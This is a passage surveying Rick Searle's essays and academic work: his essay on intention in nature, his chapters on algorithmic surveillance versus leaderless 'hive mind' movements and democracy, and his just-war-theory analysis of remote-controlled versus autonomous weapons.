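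Searle answered with "From Athena to AI: The Past and Future of Intention in Nature," which became chapter 14 of *Wandering Towards a Goal*, edited by Aguirre, Foster and Merali (2018). The essay opens as a mock-ancient tale in which Aristagoras of Miletus, a defender of the gods, conspires to gather the Greeks who have begun to doubt that the gods control human fates and events in the world.

The setting, Miletus, fits the contest's question because it was the home of Thales, whom later Greeks credited with explaining the world through water instead of the will of the gods. Searle titled his prologue "Gods, Water, Fire." The middle part, "How Aims and Intention Arise from Mindless Matter," addresses the question directly.

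The conclusion is titled "Hyperobjects and the Retreat of Logos." "Hyperobject" is the philosopher Timothy Morton's word for something, such as global warming, that is too spread out in time and space for anyone to perceive whole. "Logos" is Greek for reason or a reasoned account. Together they suggest a worry that people are losing their grasp of the systems around them. The essay's main title describes a history that runs from a goddess to AI, but it does not commit Searle to the view that machines have aims of their own.

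He had been more direct about purpose in nature three years earlier, in his exchange with Bolognesi. He did not think the universe followed "any necessary telos," meaning a built-in goal, and he called life and sentience lucky miracles. So humans should not assume the universe has a place for them and would have to work to secure one. Bolognesi did not believe in a cosmic goal either. He thought complexity grows from below and can give the illusion of purpose. Searle's view fits his case against determinism, since a universe without a goal does not guarantee that technology will turn out well.

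When Laurence, who also read Searle at the IEET, asked whether freedom was more likely to grow or to disappear, Searle replied that the two possibilities "march in parallel," because every new capacity for freedom is also a new capacity for oppression. He hoped freedom would win, and thought the essay's ending reflected the general mood as much as anything. He agreed with the economist John Maynard Keynes that the long run is a poor guide to current affairs. He wrote that people should do what good they can, even though the second law of thermodynamics will eventually undo everything if human stupidity doesn't do so first.

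## Academic work on machine ethics, democracy and autonomous weapons

Searle has published little academic work, and most of it comes from *Rethinking Machine Ethics in the Age of Ubiquitous Technology*, a book he edited with the philosopher Jeffrey White. He wrote two of its twelve chapters, one on robots in war and one on the internet and democracy. He later published two more versions of the chapter on democracy.

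### The book with Jeffrey White

IGI Global, an academic publisher in Pennsylvania, released White and Searle's 331-page book on May 31, 2015, according to the University of Twente's catalog. The publisher says the book is meant to address concerns about intelligent machines before society fully adopts them, and recommends it to policymakers, technology developers and students as well as academics.

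The twelve chapters fall into five parts. The first, on people's growing dependence on intelligent machines, opens with Searle's chapter on democracy. The second is about what machines can reveal about human morality. In one chapter, Rafal Rzepka and Kenji Araki use bloggers' accounts of their experiences as a source of knowledge about average moral opinion. The third part is about human enhancement, including its use in the workplace, and the fourth is about technologies that put distance between people in education and war. The last part covers topics ranging from two realms of machine ethics to Aristotle's four causes, and includes Searle's chapter on robots in war.

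Searle's chapters are machine ethics in a broad sense, since they are more about how machines affect politics and war than about how machines should behave.

White had a conventional academic career, while Searle's public record shows none. He received a doctorate in philosophy from the University of Missouri in 2006 with a dissertation on conscience. From 2010 to 2015 he taught at KAIST, a technical university in South Korea, where his courses included robot ethics. There is no public account of how he met Searle or how they divided the editing. White published in the *International Journal of Technoethics* in 2011 and Searle did in 2016, so White may have introduced him to the journal, but that would not explain how they came to edit a book together in 2015.

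### How sharing becomes power

Searle's essay on democracy contrasts two futures for the internet described in 1997 by Mark Pesce, the inventor of a language for three-dimensional scenes on the web. The internet might become a panopticon, a prison in which a single jailer sees everyone, or an asylum run by the inmates. Searle associates algorithms with the prison and "hive minds" with the asylum.

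In the 2016 version, Searle explains how companies built the prison. After the dot-com crash, they found a way to make money from the great deal people share about themselves online, by giving away their services and selling personalized advertising. To personalize it, they had to monitor their users. This produced more information than anyone could read, so companies used algorithms to search it and sort people into types.

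Once a person is classed as a type, others can target her. If a woman searches for help with her debts, for example, an algorithm may class her as short of money, which could attract a bank selling loans or a swindler. Searle says people become targets for products, criminal investigations and scams. He adds that algorithms increasingly define who a person is for others, even if not for herself.

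In the last step, power goes to those who can find meaningful patterns in the data and act on them fastest. Searle thought this process had gone furthest in finance, but he saw the same model in policing, commerce, the security services and the running of cities.

Searle argues that the National Security Agency could not have imagined its huge data center in Utah if private companies had not first built a communications system on mass surveillance. Those companies depended on ordinary people carrying the tracking devices, so, in his words, "we had done it to ourselves." He exaggerates how new this was, since the agency was collecting copies of telegrams decades before the web. But that program also relied on private companies, which supports his larger point that governments build their surveillance on commercial systems.

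The step from free services to tracking is one of the weaker ones in the argument. Advertising can fund free services without tracking anyone, as it did when broadcasters sold airtime according to the program. Only personalized advertising needs personal data. This helps Searle's case for political control, because a law against tracking could break the chain without ending free services.

Speed also matters less outside finance. Two traders who notice the same bargain are racing each other, but a police force gains little from identifying a suspect one second sooner. In politics, having information that opponents lack probably matters more than acting on it quickly.

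Searle also describes sharing as something the internet "seems to naturally produce," which is odd coming from a critic of technological determinism. Companies design their sites to make people share more. He makes this clearer in his blog posts on Silicon Valley.

### Hive minds and the three versions

Searle's "hive minds" are the lateral, almost leaderless movements that appeared in the 2010s, when the internet let people organize without a party or central command. Occupy Wall Street is an example. These movements seemed to fulfill the internet's promise of greater freedom because they could challenge governments that ordinary citizens could not challenge alone.

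He thinks this hope is linked to the fear of surveillance because both depend on the same connections. Searle describes how communications technology enabled these movements and also helped others suppress them. A protester who posts the time and place of a march reaches thousands of supporters, but she also informs the police, and the record of who replied can later help the authorities find the organizers.

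The three versions of the essay are each 13 or 14 pages long. The 2015 chapter is called "Algorithms versus Hive Minds and the Fate of Democracy." Searle published the article in the *International Journal of Technoethics* the next year with the subtitle "A Premonition of Democracy's Future." In its abstract, he says that understanding how hopes and fears about the internet are connected is necessary for both democracy and technoethics, the academic field that studies the ethics of technology in society.

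The article came out a few months before Donald Trump won the American presidential election. Searle (2018) returned to the subject in *Algorithms vs. Hive Minds: Preserving Democracy's Future in the Age of AI*, a chapter in a collection edited by Rocci Luppicini. He wrote that reality had turned out far more complicated. The internet had weakened institutions, but it had also strengthened authoritarian populism, in which leaders claim to speak for the people while attacking limits on their own power.

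In the 2018 version, Searle also argues that the political right mobilized the hive mind in 2016, and that this led people to demand more algorithmic control by internet platforms. He concludes that algorithms and hive minds are two forms of the same process, and that both threaten democracy unless the public brings them under control.

This is an improvement, because it explains how one of Pesce's futures can help produce the other. But "hive mind" is a poor name for what happened in 2016. Trump's campaign had a leader, a party and a lot of money, so it was very different from a leaderless protest, even if many of its supporters organized themselves online.

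Searle's remedy is also difficult. He wants citizens to give up the internet's founding mythology and assert political control, but he counts authoritarian states among the builders of the panopticon, so government control is not enough. David Brin's question on the blog about who would supervise the officials applies here too.

The concern persists. According to the Schwartz Reisman Institute's *Democracy Rewired*, AI systems have already eroded individual rights and polarized political debate, though they could also give citizens better access to information. Halpin (2025), in *Artificial intelligence versus collective intelligence*, draws a contrast similar to Searle's but traces it to the assumption that intelligence belongs to individuals.

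### Just war theory and the debate about robots

Searle's other chapter, "Robots in Warfare and the Occultation of the Existential Nature of Violence," uses just war theory, a philosophical tradition about when and how people may fight. The theory has three parts, which philosophers usually call by their Latin names:

- *Jus ad bellum* is about when to go to war. A state needs a just cause and a legitimate authority to declare war. The expected good must be in proportion to the harm, and war must be a last resort.
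- *Jus in bello* is about how to fight. Soldiers must distinguish combatants from civilians, and they may not cause civilian harm out of proportion to the military gain.
- *Jus post bellum* is about what the parties owe each other and the victims afterward, such as fair terms of peace, trials for war crimes and help with rebuilding.

A fully autonomous weapon chooses and attacks targets without a human deciding. Searle claims that both supporters and opponents of such weapons argue only about *jus in bello*. They ask, for example, whether a robot could tell a farmer from a fighter, but not whether owning robots would make a country quicker to start a war.

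He was largely right about the emphasis. In *Robots and Respect*, the philosopher Robert Sparrow describes two rounds of debate between Ron Arkin, an influential advocate of autonomous weapons, and his critics, then looks for the source of people's unease about killer robots in the foundations of *jus in bello*. The collection *The Future of Just War* also places Steele and Heinze's chapter, *From Smart to Autonomous Weapons*, under *jus in bello*. Only one of its ten chapters is about what happens after a war.

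But "only" is too strong, because the philosopher Peter Asaro had already warned in 2008 that robot soldiers would make it easier for leaders to take an unwilling nation into war, and the roboticist Noel Sharkey had made a similar point. Searle's complaint is more accurate about *jus post bellum*, and Arnott (2017) made the same one in *A Jus Post Bellum Analysis of Lethal Autonomous Weapons*, a master's thesis at the University of York.

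### The case for remote control

Searle thinks that fully autonomous weapons would probably make states less likely to follow the rules on starting and ending wars. He thinks remote-controlled weapons might make states more likely to follow the rules on starting, fighting and ending wars, if engineers designed them with ethics in mind. He compares these weapons with the ways countries already fought from a distance, so he does not need to show that a drone is better than a soldier on the ground.

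The "occultation" in his title means hiding. Searle believes that all modern war hides violence from the people responsible for it, and he hopes remote control could partly undo this. A bomber pilot may never see who died, but a drone operator can watch the target before the attack and the bodies after it, and the recording could later serve as evidence in court. If an autonomous weapon makes the decision to attack instead, perhaps nobody on the attacking side sees the killing. Voters and leaders would then have less reason to ask whether a war was necessary or what they owed its victims.

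Searle himself helps to reveal a problem with the argument. He reported that American combat air patrols by drones had increased by 1,200 percent since 2005, and that 75 countries had drone programs. He expected countries that could not match American spending on conventional weapons to turn to cheap drones and then to autonomous weapons. An enemy can jam the signal to a remote-controlled drone, and the signal takes time to arrive. Human pilots may also be unable to steer each drone in a large swarm.

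These are strong military reasons to remove the human operator. A country that kept its weapons under remote control for ethical reasons could lose to one that did not, so the weapons Searle prefers may only be a step towards the ones he fears. To avoid this, countries would need an agreement that rivals could verify. Compliance would be hard to check, because a software change might turn one kind of weapon into the other.

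The best reply to his claim about *jus ad bellum* is that this part of just war theory applies to decisions to go to war, which weapons do not make. If a president attacks another country before trying diplomacy because robots will keep American casualties low, the president has broken the rule of last resort, but the rule itself is as clear as before. No one can calculate whether making war less deadly for one side would cause more harm overall, because that depends on how many wars follow, how long they last and how the other side responds. New weapons also change what war is, so comparing the number of wars before and after their arrival may be misleading.

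Searle's argument still partly holds, because he claims that autonomous weapons would weaken adherence to the rules, not that they would change the rules themselves. But this is a claim about behavior, so general principles cannot establish it. He needs evidence about how leaders behave when their own side has less to lose in war.

The evidence on low-risk war also counts against remote control. In the 1999 Kosovo war, NATO pilots flew high to stay safe. The Institute of Network Cultures' *That Others May Die* (2018) describes the philosopher Grégoire Chamayou's criticism of drones and cites Amnesty International's complaint that flying high protected soldiers by exposing civilians to greater danger. Chamayou thinks drones take the same logic further, because their operators are practically invulnerable.

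A drone can fly low without endangering a pilot, so a military using one can avoid the mistake made in Kosovo. But it keeps its operator as safe as an autonomous weapon would. If leaders start unnecessary wars because their own soldiers will not die, remotely controlled drones will tempt them just as much. Searle can answer only that people would see more of the violence, but that depends on governments releasing the recordings, which good design cannot force them to do.

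*Crimes of Dispassion*, a later article on autonomous weapons, takes up an older worry of the mathematician Norbert Wiener and the philosopher Günther Anders that replacing human labor with systems makes killing more dispassionate and more frequent. A drone operator who works through a list of targets on a screen is already part of such a system.

Searle is more convincing about the aftermath of war. Arnott gives a fuller account of what autonomous weapons might take away. Soldiers sometimes recognize an enemy's humanity and show mercy, and their experience of fighting can turn them against future wars. Afterward, people who did wrong can tell the truth about it and ask forgiveness. A machine can't do any of this. A remotely controlled weapon at least has an operator who made the decision and can answer for it.

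Supporters of autonomous weapons can reply that a robot feels neither hatred nor a desire for revenge, so it might commit fewer crimes, which would leave less need for truth commissions. Arnott allows for this serious objection by accepting, for the sake of argument, that the machines would fight ethically. Arnott concludes that preventing suffering must be traded off against repairing relationships, and leaves readers to decide how much weight to give each. That seems more reasonable than treating the loss of human contact as decisive, since most victims would presumably prefer not to have been harmed at all.

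Regan and Davidovic propose remedies other than remote control. They accept that weapons using AI bring distinctive risks, both for the decision to go to war and for the fighting. They want states to test these weapons rigorously for safety and reliability before using them, and to review whether they can comply with the law. Testing could reduce mistakes on the battlefield, but more reliable weapons might also make leaders more tempted to go to war.

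In 2015, Searle described autonomous weapons as about to arrive. Washburn (2025) notes in *Killer Robots* that a 2021 United Nations report suggested an autonomous drone in Libya had attacked a person without human input, and that Israel has used similar technology. In an interview with Whittaker, published as *Elke Schwartz*, the political theorist Elke Schwarz said that defense technology companies have since used the wars in Ukraine and Gaza as laboratories for their products.

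The debate is also broader now than the one Searle criticized. *Realities of Autonomous Weapons* (2025) includes a survey on stories about weaponized AI and a chapter on how people in Japan justify and oppose such weapons, with examples from manga.

### Reception

There is little evidence of how other scholars received this work. No review of the 2015 book is known, and it is unclear how often Searle's chapters have been cited. His essay on democracy appeared in three versions, which shows some interest, but IGI Global published all of them, and he was an editor of the book that contained the first. The Information Resources Management Association lists the 2018 chapter, *Algorithms vs. Hive Minds*, twice, so it may also have been reprinted.

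Later writers share some of his concerns, especially Arnott on the aftermath of war, but this does not show that they had read him. Worries about surveillance and killer robots were common by 2015, so they could easily have reached similar conclusions on their own.
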